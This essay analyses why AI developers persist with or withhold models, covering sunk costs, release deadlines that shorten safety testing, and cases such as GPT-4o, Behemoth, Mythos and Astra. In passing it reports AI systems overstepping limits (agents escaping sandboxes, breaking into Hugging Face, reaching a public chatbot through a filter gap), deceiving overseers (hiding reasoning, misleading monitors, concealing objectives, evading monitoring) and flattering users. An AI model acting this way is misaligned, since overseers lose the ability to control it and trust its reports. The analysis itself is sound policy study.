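Executives may persist with a project that is bad for shareholders because stopping would reveal something about themselves. Economists call this an agency problem, meaning that someone acting for others has different interests and better information than they do. Unlike in Staw's account of self-justification, the executive doesn't need to believe in the project. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut developed this argument in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989).

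In one model, a manager chooses a project and later learns privately that it is going badly. Outsiders see only whether the manager changes course. Suppose half of all managers are good at choosing projects, and that a good manager's projects go wrong 20% of the time and a poor manager's 60%. If managers always stopped failing projects, an investor who saw one stop should lower the chance that the manager is good from 50% to 25%. A manager who carries on avoids that damage to their reputation for now. If the damage would reduce the manager's future pay by more than their share of the project's losses, carrying on is rational for the manager, and the owners bear the cost.

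The explanation depends on the bad news being private, so it can be tested. Harrison and Harrell (1993) found in an experiment that people with private information and a personal incentive to continue were more likely to persist with unprofitable projects. If outsiders already know that a project is failing, they learn nothing new when the company stops it. Publishing test results, or letting outside evaluators into the company, should therefore make a decision not to release a model easier as well as better informed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic intends to have evaluators working inside the company.

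Investors take the cancellation of a weak model as a sign that the company's research is going badly, but they can take the withholding of a model that is too good at breaking into computers as a sign that the research is going well. This may be why Anthropic's announcement about Mythos did the company so little harm. If this is right, executives would be most tempted to hide bad news when a model is both mediocre and unsafe, or when its faults suggest careless training. They might also be tempted to describe a commercial disappointment as a safety decision.

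*Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* (2010), by Duncan Simester and Juanjuan Zhang, describes a related problem in a model of a firm that rewards managers for successful products. If the bonus for success is $1 million and a manager sees a 10% chance of earning it, continuing is worth an expected $100,000 to the manager and stopping is worth nothing. The firm could also pay managers to stop bad products, but they would have less reason to work hard on good ones, because they could be paid without succeeding. The firm may then have to pay even more for success or accept that some bad products will reach the market.

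Shares and share options create similar incentives at an AI company. Staff gain if a launch raises the share price, but nobody can observe the disaster that a refusal to launch prevented. Paying safety staff for blocking models would reward them for blocking harmless ones too. A fixed salary with no shares for the people who estimate the risk would avoid both problems, but it would make skilled people harder to recruit.

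Because Anthropic's founders control the company, shareholders can't fire them for announcing bad news. Their reputations are still at stake, though, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists Amodei's reputation among its risk factors. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Admitting this does the managers little harm, because it reflects on the technology as a whole. Telling investors that the next model has failed its tests would be much harder.

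### When release costs more than refusal

Financial pressure doesn't always favor release. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes media reports that traced the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and Amazon took the finding to the White House.

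A developer that has paid for training and then loses the product days after launch is worse off than one that delayed, because it has disappointed its customers as well as its investors. In the running example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the government will withdraw the model, at a cost of $5 billion to the developer. That takes $0.25 billion off the value of release and lowers the highest acceptable chance of harm from 7.5% to 6.25%. This cancels the increase from counting half of the training cost as a reason to release.

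Such a threat can influence a developer more than the prospect of a disaster, because an official can act quickly and before anyone is hurt. Compensation after a catastrophe is remote and limited by what the company owns, and Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Commercial damage from the June order is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. Revenue rose 47% in the following quarter, after rising 144% in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, dissatisfaction with some of the company's models and possibly seasonal effects. Anthropic's valuation rose from nearly $1 trillion in June to more than $1.4 trillion in November, so investors evidently did not expect the government to keep switching off its products. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, predicted a quick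 reconciliation followed by more disputes. He also thought the order might make OpenAI hesitate to launch its next model because it feared losing billions in revenue.

Such hesitation improves safety only if officials act against the dangerous models. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model that can write secure code. Amazon's motives were also open to question, because it sells competing models. If the critics are right, the order punished Anthropic for a capability its rivals were also selling, and a developer would have learned more about the politics of release than about its risks.

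The government has also penalized Anthropic for refusing to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk, a decision the company is still fighting in court. That dispute was over how customers could use models already on sale, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer shelved a new one. But a developer that releases a model with restrictions instead of withholding it can expect some of its customers, including powerful ones, to object to them.

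## Release dates and the time left for safety testing

Anthropic owes its suppliers payments that fall due over many years. A release date is a smaller commitment, but it forces a decision in a particular week and can shorten the tests that decision depends on.

### What a week of delay costs

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, made the commercial case against delay in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026. He argued that developers earn back "a significant fraction" of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the period when the model can earn high margins.

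Ball was objecting to government delays. Officials had just restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and he complains that nobody knew how a company could get permission for a general release. He gives no figures for the window. He was also about to join OpenAI, though he says the essay doesn't represent the company's views.

In the running example, release brings in $1.5 billion. If that money arrives evenly over the 26 weeks before a rival releases a better model, each week of delay costs about $58 million.

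The cost of a one-week delay depends heavily on whether a rival is about to release a model. Without a rival, the developer would earn the same $1.5 billion a week later, and at 10% interest a year the delay would cost about $3 million. With a rival, if sales start high and fall steadily to nothing by week 26, losing the first week costs about $113 million. Nearly all the cost of delay comes from losing sales to competitors, so most of it would disappear if every developer had to wait equally long.

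The developer loses $58 million a week whether it spent $50 million or $500 million on training, so the argument against delay need not rely on sunk costs, though talk of earning back the training cost can make it sound that way. The training cost matters for the next model, because a company that expects long delays every time may decide that training isn't worthwhile. That is a fair objection to unpredictable government delays, but not a reason to release a particular model this week.

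If serious harm would cost the developer $20 billion, another week of testing is worth its $58 million cost when it cuts the chance of harm by about 0.3 percentage points. In the earlier case, where only testing could show whether the chance was 2% or 20%, releasing the model untested loses money on average, but a safe model is worth $1.1 billion. The developer should therefore be willing to wait up to 19 weeks for a reliable answer.

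The developer that would bear only $5 billion of the loss would release the model whatever the test result, so the test is worth nothing to it. That developer has no commercial reason to resist a release date that cuts testing short.

The government's delays were shorter than Ball feared, at least for OpenAI. He expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, and he saw no date for one. But *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after Ball's essay appeared. Until then only "trusted partners" had access, because the government had asked for time to assess the model. At the example's rate, 13 days cost about $107 million, less whatever the partners paid.

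### Why testing loses the time

Suppose a developer plans 16 weeks of training and four weeks of testing, and announces a launch in week 20. If training takes 19 weeks and the launch date doesn't change, an overrun of less than a fifth removes three-quarters of the testing time.

When earlier stages run late, testing loses time because it comes last. Customers are also less likely to notice shorter testing than a late launch or a model that is worse than the company promised. Hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether a safety report took four weeks or one, and the report may look much like the one the testers would have written with more time.

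A release date also shifts the burden of proof. Without a date, somebody has to argue that the model is ready. Once a company has invited the press and briefed its customers, the launch will go ahead unless somebody argues against it, and that person has had one week to gather evidence. A deadline may also tempt executives to accept more risk, but it weakens the evidence even if they don't.

Testers can recover some of the lost time by starting before training ends, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. But the developer keeps changing the model, so the version customers receive may differ slightly from the one tested.

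### OpenAI's launches, 2024 to 2026

The detailed public accounts of rushed testing are about OpenAI, partly because its current and former staff have talked to reporters. We can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI's rivals test for longer.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted, the company's leaders set the date, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure to meet it. The testers did the work in one week. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one of three anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe.

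OpenAI disputed the interpretation more than the facts. A member of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said a week was enough but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best approach. The team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

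In April, the team had also agreed with senior executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it let the company keep its launch date without releasing the newest model, but it still relied on one week of tests to detect a serious problem. Staff expected the model to pass, and the report contains no evidence that the rush let a dangerous model through. It does show that when time ran short, the company kept the launch date and shortened the testing.

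A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing further. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary published on April 11, eight people said that staff and other groups had recently had just days to assess new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some worrying abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025). They reportedly had less than a week with o3, a newer model. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". OpenAI released o3 on April 16.

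OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee criticized the practice of testing checkpoints, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder.

The reply about automation is partly convincing. Software can run in a day tests that took people weeks in 2022, and by 2025 testers knew from earlier models what to look for. But automated tests help much less with abilities nobody has thought to test for. If people needed two months of exploring GPT-4 to find some of its abilities, testers with one week to explore a stronger model would probably miss similar ones.

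In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o four days after the release began, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway, which it admitted was the wrong call.

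This is evidence that a company can override vague warnings when a launch is already under way. OpenAI gave more weight to favorable numbers than to unfavorable impressions. It said that it would let such concerns block future launches even when it couldn't measure them. OpenAI didn't blame a deadline, so this is not evidence of schedule pressure.

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left the company. In an essay in The Atlantic, he said that the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI said that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

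Robinson criticized a policy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Ball defends the general idea, arguing that developers can't make systems safe through reasoning alone and need to see how well their guardrails work with large numbers of real users.

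The flattering update fits Ball's argument fairly well, since users exposed a fault within days that the tests had missed, and the company could undo the release. But some of those users had been talking to a model that endorsed whatever they told it. Learning from mistakes works much worse if the first mistake is a serious cyberattack, or if the developer has published the weights and can't withdraw them. Developers of more dangerous models therefore have to learn more before release, which is when a deadline does the most damage.

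Companies do sometimes delay releases. OpenAI delayed the release of a model called Astra in August 2026 and said it was strengthening its security systems and practices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed security incidents involving their models, and a US senator had written to both companies the day before the announcement. A delay is easier to justify when everyone already knows the reason, so this one is weak evidence of what a company would do about a worrying result known only to a few testers, which would create no public pressure.

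### When stopping takes an action

Experiments on escalation suggest that a launch isn't always harder to stop when it will go ahead unless somebody intervenes. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) starts from research on regret. In one study, people read about two soccer coaches whose teams both lost 3–0, one after changing his players and the other after keeping the same team. Most (78%) thought that the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When people also read that both teams had lost their previous matches, only 31% thought so, which suggests that people expect someone to act after a failure.

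Feldman and Wong applied this to Arkes and Blumer's radar story. Participants imagined that they had started a $10 million project and had spent half the money when a competitor launched a much better product. For some, the project would close unless they acted to authorize more money. For others, the company had already approved the whole budget, and the project would continue unless they ordered it to stop. Everyone rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100, with these averages:

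| Experiment | Continuing takes an action | Stopping takes an action | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Hong Kong students | 57 | 40 | 0.62 |
| 2: US adults online | 54 | 45 | 0.27 |
| 3: US adults online | 50 | 39 | 0.31 |
| 4: Hong Kong students | 54 | 44 | 0.41 |

The combined effect was d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). The difference in the second experiment was not statistically significant by itself. In the fourth experiment, participants rated their willingness before and after imagining how they would feel if the project succeeded or failed. The combined figure uses the later ratings. The earlier ones gave a smaller difference of 0.27.

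After bad news, people were less willing to continue when continuing was the default. If this carries over to AI, a release that will happen by default should be slightly easier to stop after a clearly failed safety test, because stopping it is a way to respond to the failure.

The result depends on people having received bad news. In a pretest with 317 people, participants were far less inclined to act after good news than after bad. The soccer study suggests that people with no news either way also prefer to leave things alone. So if one week of testing misses a fault that four weeks would have found, the executives have no failure to respond to, and the launch goes ahead by default.

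Feldman and Wong used only one scenario and advise against strong conclusions until others have tried different ones. Their participants could also stop the project without anyone else's approval, whereas a tester who finds a fault three days before a launch has to persuade executives who have already told customers about the launch.

A common piece of advice is to require an executive to approve each release. This helps when tests are unfinished, because the model can't be released without a signature. But after a bad result, signing becomes the way to take action, and the experiments suggest that people may then be more inclined to sign. A company could keep the requirement but, after a failed test, ask the executives whether to order a halt.

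The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986 is the best-known case in which the default overrode a warning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. NASA managers objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The presidential commission on the accident put part of the blame on NASA's schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), thinks schedule pressure alone is a poor explanation, since NASA had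 already postponed this flight several times that month. In her account, the seals had been damaged on earlier flights that returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. If she is right, moving one release date will not help much at an AI developer that has released several models despite doubtful test results and seen no disaster.

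### Making the date easier to move

Shevlane and colleagues advise against promising release dates to customers or investors, and the example can show how much such a promise might cost. Suppose that missing a promised date costs $200 million in refunds and lost confidence, on top of the $58 million for a week's delay. An extra week of testing is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of harm by at least 1.3 percentage points, instead of 0.3. The promise makes the developer much less willing to keep testing, even though the model is the same.

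Business customers need some notice because they build products on these models. A developer can give it by announcing the date once testing is done, or by promising an improved model without naming the version. OpenAI's fallback for GPT-4o left it free to switch versions. A company that promises nothing still faces pressure from rivals' launches, and the Financial Times report linked OpenAI's shorter tests to that competition.

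Following Shevlane and colleagues' advice to keep other work ready for idle chips also saves money. If a $500 million run lasts 16 weeks, it uses about $31 million of computing a week. A developer with nothing else to run wastes that much each week it pauses, which gives its managers an argument for carrying on. Large developers should find it easy to keep other work ready, since experiments already take up most of their research computing. Chips need not sit idle during a delayed release either, because those meant to serve the new model can serve older ones.

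A minimum testing period would protect testing time more directly, because a late training run would then delay the launch. In the example with 16 weeks of training, a three-week overrun would move the launch from week 20 to week 23. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a version of this for internal use. A legislature would set a waiting period, 10 days at first and perhaps 90 later, during which the developer could use a new model only for safety testing. The period would start when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights. Testers would therefore examine the same model that staff later used, which answers the complaint about checkpoints.

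If only one developer applied such a wait to its public releases, a 10-day wait would cost it about $82 million in the example and a 90-day wait about $742 million, half of everything the model would earn. Few companies would accept the longer wait alone. A law that applied to every developer would cost each of them far less, because their rivals would be waiting too. A fixed period also doesn't guarantee thorough testing, because a company could let most of it pass without running a difficult test, and annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find.

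Testers can also do more of their work before training ends. In *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as before launch. Groups that already know a model's weaknesses need less time with the finished version, so an overrun would do less harm. But OpenAI named no partner and set no terms of access, so nothing yet prevents it from cutting the early tests short too.

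## What developers did with trained models they doubted

Meta abandoned a finished model in 2025 because it performed poorly. Anthropic withheld one from the public in April 2026 because it was too good at hacking, and OpenAI delayed another for about four weeks that August for a similar reason. Developers can therefore refuse or postpone a release after paying for training. But no developer is publicly known to have permanently given up a model that was both dangerous and commercially strong. Past spending and expected profit should make that kind of model the hardest to give up.

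### Meta's Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, while a much larger one, Behemoth, was still in training. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion weights, of which it used 288 billion at a time, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Meta pre-trained it on about 32,000 chips but did not publish the cost. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, the run would have cost about $1.5 million a day, or roughly $150 million over 100 days.

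Meta planned to launch Behemoth in April but postponed it, first to June and then to "fall or later", according to Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder reported that engineers were struggling to improve meaningfully on earlier versions and that some developers worried the model would not live up to Meta's public claims. Meta had finished training the model by July, but it still did poorly in internal tests, according to a New York Times report summarized in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. The teams working on it had stopped testing after Meta announced a new superintelligence lab in June. News came in August that the group under Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, had dropped Behemoth and started a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark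 Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

Meta never gave a reason itself, so the explanation comes from unnamed employees. When TechCrunch asked about the talk of abandoning Behemoth, a spokesperson said Meta would keep releasing open models and added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically" (the interview appears in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*).

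The sunk-cost experiments suggest that the wish not to waste money should matter most for a mediocre model like Behemoth, yet Meta shelved it. A change of leadership probably made that easier. Wang had no part in starting Behemoth, and Fortune reported that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for its problems. The people at the top could therefore drop the model without admitting a mistake of their own. The California banks that Staw, Barsade and Koput studied also wrote off more bad loans after their senior executives changed. But Wang's group was also considering a move from open models to closed ones, and it may have dropped Behemoth partly for that reason.

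Shelving Behemoth also cost Meta little. Meta lets people download its Llama models, so it had little revenue to lose, and a disappointing release could have hurt its reputation. Even a $150 million training run was small compared with the roughly $72 billion Meta planned to spend on capital projects that year. Behemoth had also already been useful, because Meta had trained Maverick partly on its output through a technique called distillation. In distillation, a smaller model learns both the correct next word and the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next word. Those probabilities contain more information than the correct word alone, so some of the money Meta spent on Behemoth went toward improving Maverick, which it did release.

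News of the model's delay may have cost Meta more than the training did. Its shares fell more than 2% on the day the press reported the delay, according to Quartz. Meta was worth well over $1 trillion, so the fall came to more than $20 billion, though other news may have contributed. Investors did not react this way when Anthropic held back Mythos.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

In March 2026 a misconfigured website exposed nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic documents, and the company confirmed that it was testing a much stronger model with selected customers (The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*). On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not release this model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of the hacking risk. It gave access to more than 40 organizations instead (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).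 Anthropic has not published what the model cost to train.

Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within six to 18 months, so Anthropic's refusal to release its own model was temporary by design. Holding back a model that can hack gives defenders time to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. Once attackers can buy an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one prevents much less harm.

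General customers waited about nine weeks for a related product, Fable 5. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and in early June the company extended it to more than 200 companies and governments. By June 9 Anthropic had launched Fable 5, which has safeguards for general use, and offered its restricted-access customers an upgrade to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research division, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable might refuse some legitimate security work.

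Anthropic has kept this arrangement, apart from an interruption that a government order caused that month. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a developer will turn down a general release for safety reasons after paying for a strong model. But the danger lay mainly in particular abilities, and Anthropic could block those and still sell a model's other abilities. The choice would have been much harder if the doubt had concerned the whole model, for example if tests had suggested that it deceived its users on ordinary tasks. A filter on hacking questions would not fix that, so the company would have had to accept the risk or lose the revenue.

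### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in the summer and fall of 2026, mostly at the training stage. In July it described cutting off staff access to a model built for long tasks, which had failed in ways that its pre-release tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

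On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whatever the release plans. OpenAI explained the resulting delays in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

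Another pause followed in September. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and, on September 25, announced that it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

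| When (2026) | What OpenAI halted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| By July 20 | Staff access to a model for long tasks | New tests based on the failures |
| Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Training under stricter security |
| Until August 28 | Its largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI restarted the run |
| August 7 to September 3 | Parts of Astra's development and release | Release with limits on hacking |
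| After September 20 | The training run whose agent reached the internet | OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one |
| Announced September 25, until October 1 | All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI resumed the work |

Reinforcement learning, the rewarded practice in post-training, comes after a developer has paid for pre-training, so OpenAI had already spent a great deal on the projects it interrupted. But these were progress decisions, and interrupting a project sacrifices much less than cancelling it. At the earlier example's $31 million of computing a week, leaving the chips idle for two weeks would waste $62 million, but the developer would keep everything it had already built. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving a figure.

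The run that went wrong in September is closer to a real write-off. 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that OpenAI would not restart it and would begin a fresh run with more measures to keep the model within its task. OpenAI did not publish how far the run had gone, which matters because abandoning a run at 90% would contradict much of the research on the completion effect, while abandoning one in its first week is easy. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running throughout the pause. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

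Only Astra's delay tested whether OpenAI would hold back a model that was nearly ready. Its training run, OpenAI's largest so far, used more than 100,000 chips, though the company has not published the cost. By September 1 OpenAI had confirmed that Astra reached the Critical level, but it released the model two days later because it now judged the safeguards sufficient. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged launch, with a limited set of organizations first and paying users within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

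OpenAI had substantial evidence for the safeguards. In its tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also set traps in a hacking exercise to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

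If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting help at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI uses other filters and monitors, so the true chance should be lower. The day after the launch, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was also better at avoiding monitoring, which makes it harder to know what the model is thinking or doing. This makes the trap tests less reassuring, because they rely on the model behaving the same way when nobody is checking.

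OpenAI released the model after four weeks of safety work. That work may have resolved the doubt, or executives may have always meant to launch in early September and wanted a respectable delay first. OpenAI published enough to make the first explanation plausible, but outsiders can't rule out the second.

OpenAI also had reasons to pause that had little to do with Astra's risks. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Several senior safety staff had already left. A developer that expects to lose researchers over a launch has less to gain from releasing, so staff who are willing to leave can counteract some of the financial pressure to release. Freedman also thought the length of such pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to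 verify a model's alignment.

Anthropic faced similar security incidents but reached the opposite conclusion. It argued in August that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. With no agreed standard for pausing, either company could defend its choice.

### The releases that leave no record

The public cases probably overstate how often developers refuse to release models they doubt. A company that holds back a model for being too powerful has good reason to announce it, and journalists quickly notice when a famous company misses a flagship launch. A company that releases a model despite doubts has little reason to publish them. The accounts of rushed testing of GPT-4o and o3 came from people who talked to reporters, and Astra is unusual because OpenAI itself published so much about the risk.

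Suppose developers have serious doubts about 20 finished models, hold back five and release 15. If the public hears about four of the models held back but only three of the doubtful releases, four of the seven known cases, or 57%, will be models held back, although the true rate is 25%.

Some decisions not to release a model also stay hidden, as the remark by Meta's spokesperson implies. Many of these unreleased models are probably research experiments or commercial disappointments, so counting them would raise the number of refusals without showing much about how developers handle danger.

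Even a complete list of trained models that developers declined to release would not show whether having trained a model makes it harder to stop. That would also require knowing how often developers with similar doubts decide not to train. Those decisions are even harder to observe, because a run that never starts has no name or launch date. The known cases do show that a developer can stop after paying for training.

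### How a partial release recovers the cost

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose an option between fully releasing a model and shelving it. In the running example, a restricted release earns $0.5 billion, enough to cover the whole cost of training, and carries a tenth of the risk of a full release.

Suppose the chance of harm from a full release is 8%. A developer that counts half the training cost as a reason to release would launch the model at an expected loss of $0.1 billion rather than shelve it. If it can restrict the release instead, it can expect to gain $0.34 billion and get back what it spent, so it has little reason to insist on a full launch, even if it hates waste.

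But a restricted release can also replace a refusal. At a 20% chance of harm, a full release would lose the developer $2.5 billion on average, so it would shelve the model if it had no other option. A restricted release has a 2% chance of harm and is worth $0.1 billion to the developer, so it releases the model that way. If the harm to everybody came to $200 billion, that release would impose an expected loss of $4 billion on society to produce $0.5 billion in sales. The option of a restricted release makes full releases of moderately risky models less likely, but it also keeps some very risky models in use that developers would otherwise have shelved.

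Restrictions also tend to loosen. Anthropic expanded access from more than 40 organizations to more than 200 in about two months, while others were asking to join. If each organization had a 0.1% chance of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 4% with 40 organizations and 18% with 200. Each addition looks reasonable because it adds very little risk, and the new customer's employees may use the model to repair important software.

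### Models that may never go on sale

A developer can recover training costs without any customers if its own staff use the model. In August 2026 Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, longer agentic tasks, and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions the company trains without intending to release them, so by that account Anthropic never considered a release and rejected it.

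Such a model could save a lot of money. If an internal model had added 10% to the productivity of $5 billion of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026, it would have been worth $0.5 billion, the entire training cost in the example. An unreleased model can also bring prestige, as when an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

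Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether their strongest models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that the companies' unreleased models are far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Researchers also say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

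Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps giving outsiders some of the benefit through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Employees who knew what a release could mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed out that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. That delay came before Anthropic had spent most of the money for the run, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a finished model.

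Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common their view is among thousands of employees. Talk of models too powerful to sell may also impress investors. But the companies had already disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments, so the anonymous accounts aren't the only evidence behind the fear about containment.

Keeping such a model inside the company reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but the model itself may still do something harmful. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems, 北京商报 reported. An outside testing partner had set up the network incorrectly.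 The two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

Internal use can carry risks that a public release doesn't. Staff may give a model access to the company's code and computers, and the model may help train its successor. The developer also has to monitor it closely, which uses up some of the savings. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. In September the company's monitoring system sent an alert within 15 minutes of the agent reaching the public chatbot, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, which is fast for people but leaves time for an agent to take many actions.

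Internal use also gives a developer less reason to be cautious before training. Before paying for a run, a developer that earns nothing from a model it can't release has to consider how likely the model is to pass its tests. If internal use were worth $0.6 billion after the cost of monitoring and any expected harm to the company, the developer would gain from a $0.5 billion run even if the finished model were certain to fail. A rule that applied only to public release would not discourage that run. OpenAI now also requires a review before its staff can use a new model.

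## Stopping rules and approval gates set before training

Before paying for any training, a developer can decide which test results would keep the finished model off the market. When executives write such a stopping rule, the model has no name or launch date, and nobody has to admit a mistake to accept a strict limit. Drug companies abandon expensive products under similar rules every year. Anthropic adopted one for AI models in 2023 and dropped its central promise in February 2026. The person who led that change argued that the rule had put pressure on the evidence used to apply it.

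### What a stopping rule can correct

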